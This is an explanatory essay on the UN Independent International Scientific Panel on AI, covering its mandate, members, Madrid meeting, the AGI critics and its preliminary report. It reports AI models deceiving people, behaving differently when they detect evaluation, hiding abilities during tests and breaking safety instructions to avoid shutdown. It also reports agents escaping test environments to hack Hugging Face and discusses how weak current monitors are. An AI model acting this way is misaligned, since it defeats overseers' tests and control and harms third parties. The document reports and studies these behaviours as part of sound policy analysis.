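# The UN Scientific Panel on AI: What Commentators Expected of It Around Its Madrid Meeting

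## What the Panel is and how it came to meet in Madrid

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a group of forty experts who advise governments on what research has established about AI's capabilities, benefits and harms, and where evidence is lacking. The United Nations General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members to three-year terms in February 2026. They first met in person in Madrid that April. Around the time of that meeting, commentators began to ask what the Panel could achieve. Some thought it would overlook the most dangerous kind of AI. Others doubted that forty people with other jobs could keep up with the field, that they could stay independent of governments and companies, or that governments would act on their reports. Many of these concerns depend on what the Assembly asked the Panel to do and how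 its members were chosen.

### The mandate

The Panel's founding document is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which most writers cite as Resolution 79/325. It gives the Panel the main task of synthesising and analysing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and issuing a summary report once a year. The Panel may add "thematic briefs as it deems necessary". The resolution does not make clear whether these belong inside the annual report, but the Panel treats them as separate, shorter papers on urgent matters. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear member states' views. The annual report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts at most two days and that the Assembly set up in the same resolution.

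The Panel reviews existing research. Nothing in the resolution lets it test AI models or make a company hand over data, although members may consult outside experts informally. The Panel's *FAQ* describes it as an "early-warning system and evidence engine", an ambitious role for a body that reviews other people's research. If a developer keeps a finding to itself and nobody outside reproduces it, the Panel has little to review.

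The Assembly also wanted the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Under that rule the Panel could report, for example, how often a given safety test fails to catch dangerous behaviour in a model, but could not tell governments to make the test compulsory. According to the FAQ, the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement powers either.

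Under the resolution, Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, both at nomination and throughout their terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution provides no new budget, so the UN has to find staff support within its existing resources. States, companies and foundations may give voluntary contributions, provided these are public. During a review of UN digital policy at the session that begins in 2027, well before members' terms end, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate.

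Military AI lies outside the Panel's mandate. The preamble explicitly limits "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to the non-military domain. Negotiators tightened this clause after the third revision of the draft in June 2025, also titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), which applied the limit only to the resolution. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, seemed to want more than the final wording allows. In the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* on 4 February 2026, a reporter asked him about the use of AI in Gaza. He replied that the weaponisation of AI was a major concern and that he hoped the Panel would clarify what was happening. The Panel can presumably assess a civilian model that an army might also use, but assessing weapons would breach its terms.

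The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that the Panel is frequently compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. The IPCC does no research of its own; scientists review the published work, and governments draw on the result when they negotiate. Both bodies are meant to turn a large and disputed literature into an account that governments with opposed interests can accept as a starting point, but their procedures are very different. Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, explains that governments help to define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, while the experts keep charge of the evidence. Governments go through those summaries line by line, which the critics in Tech Policy Press'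 *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report* regard as the IPCC's most serious independence problem. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, whereas the Panel must report every year, and the Panel's founding resolution does not provide for a body of member states to approve the text.

### From an advisory report to forty names

The proposal came from the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023 to advise him. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, among other things. Member states took up both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future.

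The Compact settled little about the Panel beyond the fact that there would be one. Spain and Costa Rica facilitated negotiations over its terms, which lasted until 26 August 2025, when the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. The speeches that day, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, show that the two largest groups of supporters wanted somewhat different things. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, stressed help with building AI capacity. He added that the bloc had been flexible in the talks but had not given up its priorities.

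The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, offered a three-year unpaid position. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. According to Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the applications. He sent his list of forty candidates to the General Assembly on 4 February 2026.

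The Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that it appointed all forty by 117 votes to 2, over an objection from the United States, for a term that ends on 11 February 2029.

The members come from 37 countries, according to the official list, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one. A separate country list in *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, comes to the same total. Co-chair Maria Ressa gave the figure as 33 at a General Assembly session on 19 June, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary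 to hear a briefing* (2026).

Those 37 countries are where members come from more than where they work. The member from Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The members from Senegal and Latvia teach at Princeton, and the member from Burkina Faso holds a chair in Luxembourg. The list is therefore a poor guide to where AI expertise is located, though it does bring in people who know more than one setting. Nineteen members are women and twenty-one are men. Most are academics, and computer scientists predominate, but the Panel also has a philosopher of technology, a specialist in children's rights online and a former physician who is now chief AI officer of a health organisation. A few hold posts at technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

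The members first met by video on 3 March 2026 and elected their two co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Maria Ressa, from the Philippines, is a journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The choice met the rule about developed and developing countries and paired an AI researcher with an expert on how technology affects public life.

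Guterres told the members at that first meeting that the world needed a shared understanding of AI based on science. He said their work would help decision-makers get "from competing claims to shared facts", and then to workable solutions. His speech, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, also has his clearest statement of how the Panel differs from the 2023 advisory body. He said the advisers' work was about policy, while the Panel's was scientific and a foundation on which others could build, which closely matches the resolution.

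He had been less careful at a summit in New Delhi on 20 February, where he said the new panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026). A literature review can show whether methods for controlling AI work, but engineers have to make them work, and someone with power over companies has to require their use.

### Madrid

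On the day the members were appointed, Spain offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting. Before the meeting, some members said publicly what they hoped the Panel would take up. Menna El-Assady, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, gave an interview to UN News shortly before it (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026, *Putting humans at the centre*). She argued for a "public digital infrastructure" that would give anyone who wants to develop AI the means to do so, and for watermarks that show whether a person or a machine produced a piece of content. Both are policy proposals, which individual members may support but the Panel may not recommend.

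The meeting opened on 22 April 2026 in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of the Spanish parliament. The Spanish government's online account, *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (La Moncloa, 2026), lists the Speaker and two ministers among those present, with Guterres joining by video link. In *Speech by the President of the Government of Spain* (2026), the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, explained the choice of venue, saying that a meeting about a common response to AI belonged in the building at the heart of Spain's national sovereignty.

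Most of Sánchez's speech was about power. He argued that a handful of companies were choosing the course of the technology when parliaments and elected governments should be. Five US firms held almost 60% of the generative AI market, he said, and the United States had 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI. He called the outcome an oligarchy. He said the Panel would help governments and the public to "untangle, comprehend and navigate" the change, which is a fair paraphrase of its mandate. He went well beyond that mandate at the end, when he cited a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In the study, models used the word "watchers" in their internal reasoning for the humans monitoring them, and behaved differently when they detected that they were being observed. "We are not going to be 'watchers'," Sánchez declared, adding that those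 present had to be leading actors in defence of the common good.

That ambition is reasonable for governments, but it is nearly the opposite of the Panel's instructions, because Resolution 79/325 mostly limits the Panel to watching and reporting. Sánchez was speaking as a politician to a mixed audience, and his "we" included states as well as scientists, so he did not necessarily misunderstand the Panel's role. But his speech shows how easily people can come to expect a lot from a body with a narrow task, and several of the later complaints about the Panel are based on those expectations.

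Besides the public ceremony, the members held working sessions in which they discussed the structure and scope of their first report and changed how they organised the drafting. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the meeting had been "an unequivocal success" and asked member states to pay for more meetings like it. Members also attended a working dinner at IE University, a private university in Madrid, where faculty asked them about risk assessment, public trust and innovation.

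On 1 July, exactly ten weeks after the Madrid meeting opened, the Panel released what it called a preliminary report. The first Global Dialogue began in Geneva five days later. According to the *Preliminary Report* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the next annual report is planned for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The commentators and their dates

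The main commentaries appeared over about three months, during which the information available to their writers changed a good deal. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), published on 11 April, eleven days before the Madrid meeting, objected that the Panel was not built to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Panel had not yet published any work, so commentators could judge only its mandate and list of members.

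Yu Xiong's article in The Conversation, where academics write for the general public, is dated 29 April, a week after the opening. Xiong likened the Panel to the IPCC and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and expected it to help establish common ground rules and standards. The comparison with the atomic agency overstates the Panel's powers, because the agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, while the Panel has no inspectors and no authority to set standards.

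Oweke published his analysis on 10 June, three weeks before the preliminary report. He is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and has first-hand knowledge of the resolution because he represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN. He was concerned about whether the Panel could be independent enough for scientists to trust it and close enough to governments for them to use it.

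Only the critics who wrote after 1 July could read the report first. They include the author of the article on independence in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine about technology and democracy, and Salvaggio (2026), whose *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* ran in the same magazine on 16 July. Salvaggio objects to the report's definition of AI because it leaves out the people who develop and train the models.

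## The argument that the Panel overlooks artificial general intelligence

The first of the main commentaries, a Fair Observer article of 11 April 2026, appeared before the Panel had met in person. It argues that the UN picked the wrong subject, because the urgent problem is artificial general intelligence (AGI) and concerns about AI in general are secondary.

The author argues that worries about today's AI will pass, as the worries about computers failing at the turn of the millennium did, but that AGI is different in kind. It would solve problems it had never met, rewrite its own code and then pursue goals that people could not control. The author thinks that early forms already exist and that advanced ones will probably follow within a few years, because large technology companies are investing $650 billion in the effort. Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis, Bengio and other prominent figures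 have warned about the risk, which the author takes to include the end of human civilisation. The Panel, however, has a broad mandate and a vague structure, and neither gives AGI any special place. The author concludes that the General Assembly is a legitimate place to discuss AGI, but should not do so through the Panel "as currently organized". The article also raises doubts about the Panel's neutrality and about whether anyone will act on its reports, but those would apply to any subject the Panel took up.

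The author would prefer the UN to follow the AGI expert group, a separate body whose 2025 report called for new institutions devoted to AGI. Failing that, the author wants Guterres to make AGI the Panel's main focus, send the group's report to everyone involved, and ask Bengio, "the only AGI expert on his panel", to start a working group. The author also wants Guterres to push for an emergency session of the General Assembly.

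However, Guterres could not have changed the Panel's focus. The Assembly set the Panel's terms, and in March he had told the members that their assessments were to be independent of every institution, including the UN, according to the UN's text of his speech. He could circulate a report or lobby for a session, but only the members could decide to create a working group on AGI.

Most of the article's case had appeared nearly four weeks earlier in the Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, which has the same $650 billion figure and many of the same names. Its signers asked for a special session on AGI and an AGI working group within the Panel, and complained that the Panel's terms of reference "do not reflect the urgency of addressing AGI". The Club of Rome's press release, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), is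 dated 16 March and mentions more than thirty signers. Most come from the Club of Rome (an international think tank on long-term global problems), its national associations, universities and futures research. One of them, Jerome Glenn, runs the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, and chaired the AGI expert group whose report the letter endorses. The article, the letter and the report are therefore closer to one argument than to three independent judgements.

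The call for a separate process for AGI is also older than the Panel. In September 2024, almost a year before the Assembly created the Panel, 230 people signed The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which asked for a special session and for a convention that could lead to a specialised agency.

### The AGI expert group and its recommendations

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) is a nonprofit made up of former presidents of the Assembly. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), David Wood, a futurist who blogs as dw2, compared it to Britain's House of Lords, where former members of the Commons often show better judgement than they did in office. At a meeting in Seoul in 2024, the Council called for a panel of experts on AGI, which its chairman, Han Seung-soo, then appointed.

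The group's official title, the High-Level Expert Panel on AGI, makes it easy to mistake for a UN body. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented the group's report to Indian readers as a warning from the United Nations. But the Council is not part of the UN's formal structure. Its declaration of April 2025 shows that it was still hoping for permanent observer status at the Assembly. The Slovak diplomat Galbavy (2025) forwarded that declaration to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*. The Scientific Panel has a much stronger claim to speak for the UN, because member states created it and voted on its members.

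Glenn chaired the nine-member AGI expert group. It included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, whose AI textbook is the standard one in universities, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later helped found two organisations that study catastrophic risks. Lan Xue, who chairs China's national committee of experts on AI governance, and Joon Ho Kwak, who advises South Korea's AI safety institute, were also members. The others were Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who manages AI policy research; José Jaime Villalobos, a Costa Rican specialist in international law; and Mariana Todorova, a former member of the Bulgarian parliament who represents her country in UNESCO's work on AI ethics. All nine believed AGI might well arrive before 2030.

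The terms of reference for the group's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, appear in the Dutch edition, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025). The Council told the group to concentrate on AGI that did not yet exist, to stress the urgency of the matter and to help mobilise the General Assembly. It also suggested that a special session was probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a global conversation. The report's call for urgent action and a special session was therefore part of the assignment. The experts may well have agreed with it, and Bengio and Russell have said similar things elsewhere, but the report is advocacy by qualified people, whereas the Assembly asked the Panel for a review of evidence.

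The report defines AGI in two ways. The introduction defines it as AI systems that match or exceed human performance on most cognitive tasks. The terms of reference say that no definition is generally accepted, then describe a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve many new problems at or above human level. A model could meet only the first definition if it did most office work well while its developers kept full control of its code. The Fair Observer article relies on the first, easier definition to argue that AGI is nearly here, and on the second to argue that it could escape control.

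The group wanted the Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures. One was a global observatory to track research and development relevant to AGI and give member states early warnings. Another was a framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves details to later protocols. The convention would sort AGI into levels of risk, each with a matching international response, from technical standards and licences up to joint research facilities for the riskier kinds. It could also set red lines that developers may not cross.

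The group also wanted an international system of best practices and certification for "secure and trustworthy AGI", but its report does not explain how the system would work. The paragraph under that heading only repeats an earlier sentence about the need for robust governance structures (extracts in dw2). *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, a later slide presentation (Glenn, 2025), adds that certifiers would verify that an AGI shares human values, stays under control, does not deceive and comes from a secure development process. Nobody has a reliable way to check most of this. The group's report itself cites an Apollo Research study which found that one of Anthropic's models often recognised when it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. If a model can tell that it is being tested, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

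The Fair Observer article overstates the last measure. It says the group recommended an agency dedicated to AGI, but the group recommended a study, preferably quick, of whether such an agency was feasible. The group mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model that others had suggested, and warned that AGI would be far more complicated to govern than nuclear energy.

UNCPGA's report also does not support the article's claim that the AGI expert group has shown the Panel to be unaware of AGI's power. The group published the report in May 2025, three months before the Assembly created the Panel and almost nine months before it appointed any members. The report recommends that the observatory draw on the future Panel's expertise and describes the observatory as supporting the Panel's work.

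### What became of the recommendations

The Council welcomed an interim version of the report in April 2025. By 28 May the group had sent the final text to the President of the General Assembly, and The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) promised official UN briefings "in the coming months". In late September, after a week in New York, Glenn (2025) wrote in *Mini Trip Report* that the briefings were still being arranged. He also described a dinner with the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, where AGI and a possible AGI working group in the Panel came up. That November he urged people to write to their presidents and foreign ministers, and said that the whole programme should take three years.

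A year after the report, its proposals had not advanced much. In May 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence*, a presentation for the Council (Glenn, 2026), listed possible next steps "for discussion". The first was "More Club of Rome letters?" Member states might also request the special session, and a "committee of the willing" might carry out the feasibility study once somebody had drafted a resolution to set it up. Villalobos was leading work on a draft treaty at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

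Governments did start to talk about the subject that autumn. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the Assembly's general debate in September, compared with five statements four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The report describes governance as moving forward through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new processes. None of these developments is the AGI session, convention, certification scheme or agency that the group wanted.

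### Does the Panel leave AGI out?

Resolution 79/325 lets the Panel study AGI, because it sets no upper limit on how capable the AI may be. The Panel can devote a chapter of its annual report or a thematic brief to the subject. The one real gap in its mandate is military matters. The AGI expert group worried about swarms of autonomous weapons and about rivalry over AGI escalating into war, and the Panel's terms exclude both. The article does not make this complaint, which would have been stronger than its complaint about the breadth of the mandate.

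The Panel's mandate allows it to study AGI but does not require it to, and critics now have better evidence than they had in April that it is overlooking the subject. Glenn's May presentation includes a statement in which Bengio regrets that the Panel had not set up a working group on AGI. The closest was a group on misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) and related safety and security issues. Bengio said most members cared much more about present harms, concentrated power, human rights, the environment and the concerns of poorer countries, which he agreed also mattered. They resisted anything that seemed hypothetical, and this resistance came from both members with industry ties and ordinary academics. He expected the first report to mention that AI models can deceive people, but not that this could lead to loss of control.

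Glenn reports the co-chair's remarks second-hand, without a date or occasion, and he was campaigning for the working group whose absence the co-chair regretted. Still, the remarks are detailed and do not flatter the co-chair's own Panel. If they are accurate, the article was right that AGI had a low priority in the spring of 2026 but wrong about the reason, because the mandate left the members free to choose and most chose other subjects. By September the Panel had nevertheless published a thematic brief on misalignment and the risk of losing human control.

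Calling Bengio the Panel's only AGI expert is fair if it means that he sat on the AGI expert group, but that is a narrow test of expertise. Computer scientists are the largest group on the Panel, and one member works at Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Hassabis, is among the authorities the article cites on AGI. Several members evidently knew enough about misalignment to form a working group on it. Perhaps few members have made AGI risk their main subject, but Bengio's statement mostly describes disagreement rather than a lack of expertise. Some of his colleagues had heard the case and did not find it convincing, or did not think it deserved so much of a short report.

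The author also seems to have missed that Bengio was already co-chair. He had been elected more than five weeks before the article appeared, and the Club of Rome had addressed its letter to the co-chairs. This somewhat weakens the charge that the Panel lacked leadership on AGI, because one of the field's best-known people warning of the danger was helping to run it. Bengio could put AGI on the agenda, but he could do little alone, because he shared the chair with Ressa and needed the cooperation of thirty-eight others. A co-chair also has to represent colleagues who disagree with him, which may leave him less free to press his own view than an ordinary member.

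The author also reports an opposite worry among critics, that the Panel's recommendations "could create obligations" at odds with countries' domestic priorities. The Panel may not prescribe policy, so it cannot create legal obligations, but it could create pressure. If it reported that a widely used safety test misses most dangerous behaviour, a government whose rules relied on that test would have to explain why it kept them, even though nobody had ordered it to change them. The author mentions this kind of influence too, and a sceptical government could reasonably watch for it. But the complaint sits oddly with the article's plea for the AGI expert group's programme, since a convention with licences and red lines would be designed to create obligations.

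### Is AGI near, and is it a separate subject?

Forecasters have moved towards the article's view of timing since April. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that another group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Both thresholds are higher than the AGI expert group's first definition, which requires only that AI match people on most cognitive tasks, so AGI in that sense would presumably come sooner. Forecasts like these could easily be off by years. Even so, planning on the assumption that AGI will not arrive during the Panel's first term, which ends in February 2029, would be a large risk.

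The claim that AGI differs in kind from today's AI is harder to settle. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026), a paper supporting the Club of Rome letter, calls AGI "a categorical, not incremental, transformation" and argues that people who miss this become complacent. The AGI expert group was more precise, arguing that today's risks come mainly from people who misuse AI, whereas AGI could plan and carry out a catastrophe by itself, perhaps faster than anyone could understand it. People who lost control of it might have no way to regain it. If that is right, the usual method of learning from accidents and then regulating would fail at the first serious loss of control.

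But AI does not have to be AGI to act on its own, without a person misusing it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not those agents counted as AGI. The AGI expert group's own examples of deception and self-preservation also come from models that companies had already released by early 2025, and the group called these examples precursors of what AGI might do.

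Glenn's presentation makes AGI look even more like a continuation of current AI by dividing it into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence across diverse tasks, and he notes that some people think it has already arrived. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself. He expects it within two to five years and says that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI becomes a superintelligence beyond human control. On this account, a body that studied only AGI would have to start with models already in use, which are also the Panel's subject.

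The critics' contrast between AGI and present AI was out of date. The Club of Rome letter describes current systems as serving "limited purposes like medical diagnosis or report writing", and Fucsko calls them domain-specific. By March 2026 a single commercial chatbot could write reports, discuss diagnoses and program software. The $650 billion does not separate AGI from present AI either. Glenn's own chart of spending by large American technology companies is headed "AI investment", which is more accurate, because much of the computing power that may one day produce AGI now runs ordinary AI products.

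AGI looks more like the far end of present trends than a separate technology, although there may be a point after which mistakes become permanent. The useful task is to watch for that point, which people can do without agreeing on what "AGI" means. In his presentation, Glenn attributes a test of this kind to Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut down a system that could, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Researchers can study each of these abilities in today's models, and the Panel can review their findings.

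### Does AGI need its own UN body?

The best case for a separate body is that the Panel depends on other people's research, so its reports will come too late if the most dangerous abilities appear first inside a company, months before outsiders can study them. This would be true even if every member shared Bengio's concerns. An agency with inspectors and a right of access could learn of these abilities earlier, and if it also issued licences, it could act on what it found. It would not compete with the Panel, because the two would do different jobs, as nuclear inspectors and physicists do.

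Another argument is that forty people from many disciplines and 37 countries will tend to publish what most of them can accept. That works well for describing harms that many researchers have measured, but poorly for an event that has never happened, might be irreversible and divides the experts. A smaller body with one subject could examine the extreme cases properly. Fucsko calls this approach anticipatory governance, meaning that institutions prepare for a technology's risks before a crisis proves them real. In an essay that Imagining the Digital Future excerpted in January 2026, Glenn similarly argued that countries should start working towards agreement on AGI early because it will be so hard to reach.

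The United States is the main obstacle to an international inspection agency. Its companies build many of the most capable models, which the agency would miss if it could not inspect those companies. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The United States had already voted against the Panel's membership, even though the Panel only writes reports, so it is hard to imagine the same government admitting UN inspectors to OpenAI.

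The nearness of AGI also weakens the case for an agency, although supporters cite it as their main reason for haste. The Panel needed more than 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to a preliminary report, even though its members are unpaid, it has no inspectors and it takes no power from governments. An AGI agency would need a feasibility study, then a treaty, ratifications, a budget and technical staff whom AI companies would also want to hire. If the November forecasts are even roughly right, it would open after the event it was meant to prevent. An agency might still be worth having, since later and more capable systems would need oversight too, but it cannot be the plan for the next two years.

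A body with AGI in its title would also spend much of its time arguing over what falls within its powers. A company could avoid inspection by insisting that its model was not AGI, and it would have a decent argument because the term has no accepted definition. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have escaped notice. A treaty could avoid this problem by naming specific abilities or quantities of computing power, but then it would be a treaty about advanced AI and would not need the term. A second scientific body would create another problem, because governments could quote whichever of the two suited them. An observatory would not be the only organisation watching, since the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, introduced indicators of AI capability in June 2025 that Glenn himself describes as a way to measure progress towards AGI.

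The case for inspection and licensing is therefore much stronger than the case for a second panel of experts, and for now it should be made to the countries where the companies are. Glenn seems to have partly accepted this, since he also proposes national licensing systems for AGI, with model legislation that parliaments could adapt. Within the UN, the working group was the easiest of the critics' requests to meet. It required enough Panel members to think AGI worth the time, but no treaty or American consent. Bengio apparently did not have that support among the members in May 2026.

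## What the Panel then said about advanced AI, and the opposite complaint

In April 2026, a Fair Observer article accused the Panel of neglecting the most powerful AI. The Panel's members have since issued a preliminary report, on 1 July, and a thematic brief, on 21 September. Neither is about AGI, but both discuss dangers that worried the article's author, such as AI that misleads its testers or escapes human control. By July, other critics were complaining that the Panel gave those dangers too much space.

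### What the preliminary report covers

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has fewer than fifty pages of main text. It starts with eight general findings on questions such as who builds the leading models and how AI affects human rights. It then covers seven domains: AI science and where it is heading; applications in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance and reliability. The last chapter lists gaps in the evidence and plans for further papers.

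The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act". They infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations, actions or decisions, and they vary in autonomy and adaptiveness. The Panel sees learning from experience, in the form of data, as the common feature of modern AI. Most of the report concerns general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, although the members find the clearest benefits in narrower tools with a well-defined job.

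Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and about 95% by the time of the report. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions meant to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The FrontierMath figures exclude the hardest tier, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

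The Panel's report also uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software or research task that an AI agent (a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision) can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. That length used to double every 6.6 months, but since October 2024 it has doubled every 4.6 months, so it now multiplies by about six in a year instead of about three and a half. If the trend continues, the Panel writes, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks.

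AI is also speeding up its own development. On one AI research engineering benchmark, agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel's members consider such results a lower bound, because models had improved since the results were published. They add that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this feedback loop to accelerate progress. The Panel thinks it makes loss of control more likely, because people may struggle to control systems that outsmart them.

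### Deception, safeguards and loss of control

The Panel writes that AI models can systematically mislead people about what they know, plan or can do, and that this behaviour is appearing more often in practice. Models may also recognise when someone is testing them. A model with both abilities could hide a dangerous skill during a safety test, whether or not a person had told it to. In the laboratory, some models have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

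According to the report, current oversight cannot manage these problems adequately, because nobody has a reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. The members review some partial remedies. People can read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this helps only if that reasoning matches what the model is doing. Researchers can also train a second program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. For commercial models whose inner workings are secret, outside evaluators would need much deeper access than they have now. Developers and regulators can monitor models after release and collect incident reports, as other dangerous industries do. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve outcomes, even if that person checks every step.

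The report lists loss of control first among the issues that AI agents raise. The risk "grows significantly" as people give these systems more freedom to act, and the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The co-chairs used stronger language in a press release on the day of publication (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. Ressa, whose work has mostly been on disinformation, said the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high.

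The report gives no probability or date for a catastrophe, and it does not grade its findings by confidence. The members describe the text as a broad consensus and do not expect every member to endorse every point. They say they cannot yet draw confident conclusions about areas such as productivity, jobs, the environment and the malicious use of biology and chemistry. They do not include loss of control among these examples, which is odd because elsewhere they call keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. A minister could learn from the report that the danger is real, but not whether the members think it likely or how far they disagree.

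Even so, the report explicitly connected deception with loss of control. That went further than Bengio had apparently expected when he made the remarks that Glenn published in May. Either the co-chair had been too pessimistic about his colleagues or some of them changed their minds.

### Is AGI in the report?

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) appears once in the body of the preliminary report, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted over time. The Panel does not define the term or estimate when AGI might arrive. The report would disappoint anyone who wanted the UN to put AGI at the centre of its work.

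Much of the substance appears under other names. Shortly before the Global Dialogue, Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was approaching or surpassing human capabilities in many domains, which is close to the less demanding of the AGI expert group's two definitions. The more demanding one involves AI that acts autonomously and edits its own code. The Panel covers autonomous agents at some length and expects progress to lead "ultimately" to self-improving systems.

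The report is weak on timing. The members sort future developments into short, medium and long term without giving years for any of them. They place mature tools for understanding how models work internally, along with established governance frameworks, in the medium term, and self-improving agents only in the long term. That order would be fortunate, but the report offers no evidence for it. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. If they are right, self-improvement could easily come before the tools for supervising it.

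The Panel could have reported what forecasters think about when AGI will arrive, even though it could not be expected to settle the date. It did this for the economy. The economic estimates it cites range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a scenario of full automation, in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also gives the median from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. A similar paragraph on AGI would have been well within its mandate, and on this narrower point the April critics were right.

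### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In July the Panel's members planned briefs on the environment, child safety and governance instruments, and perhaps on sectors such as space and financial markets. They did not list misalignment, but they left room for pressing issues as they arose. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Panel made that incident the subject of its first thematic brief.

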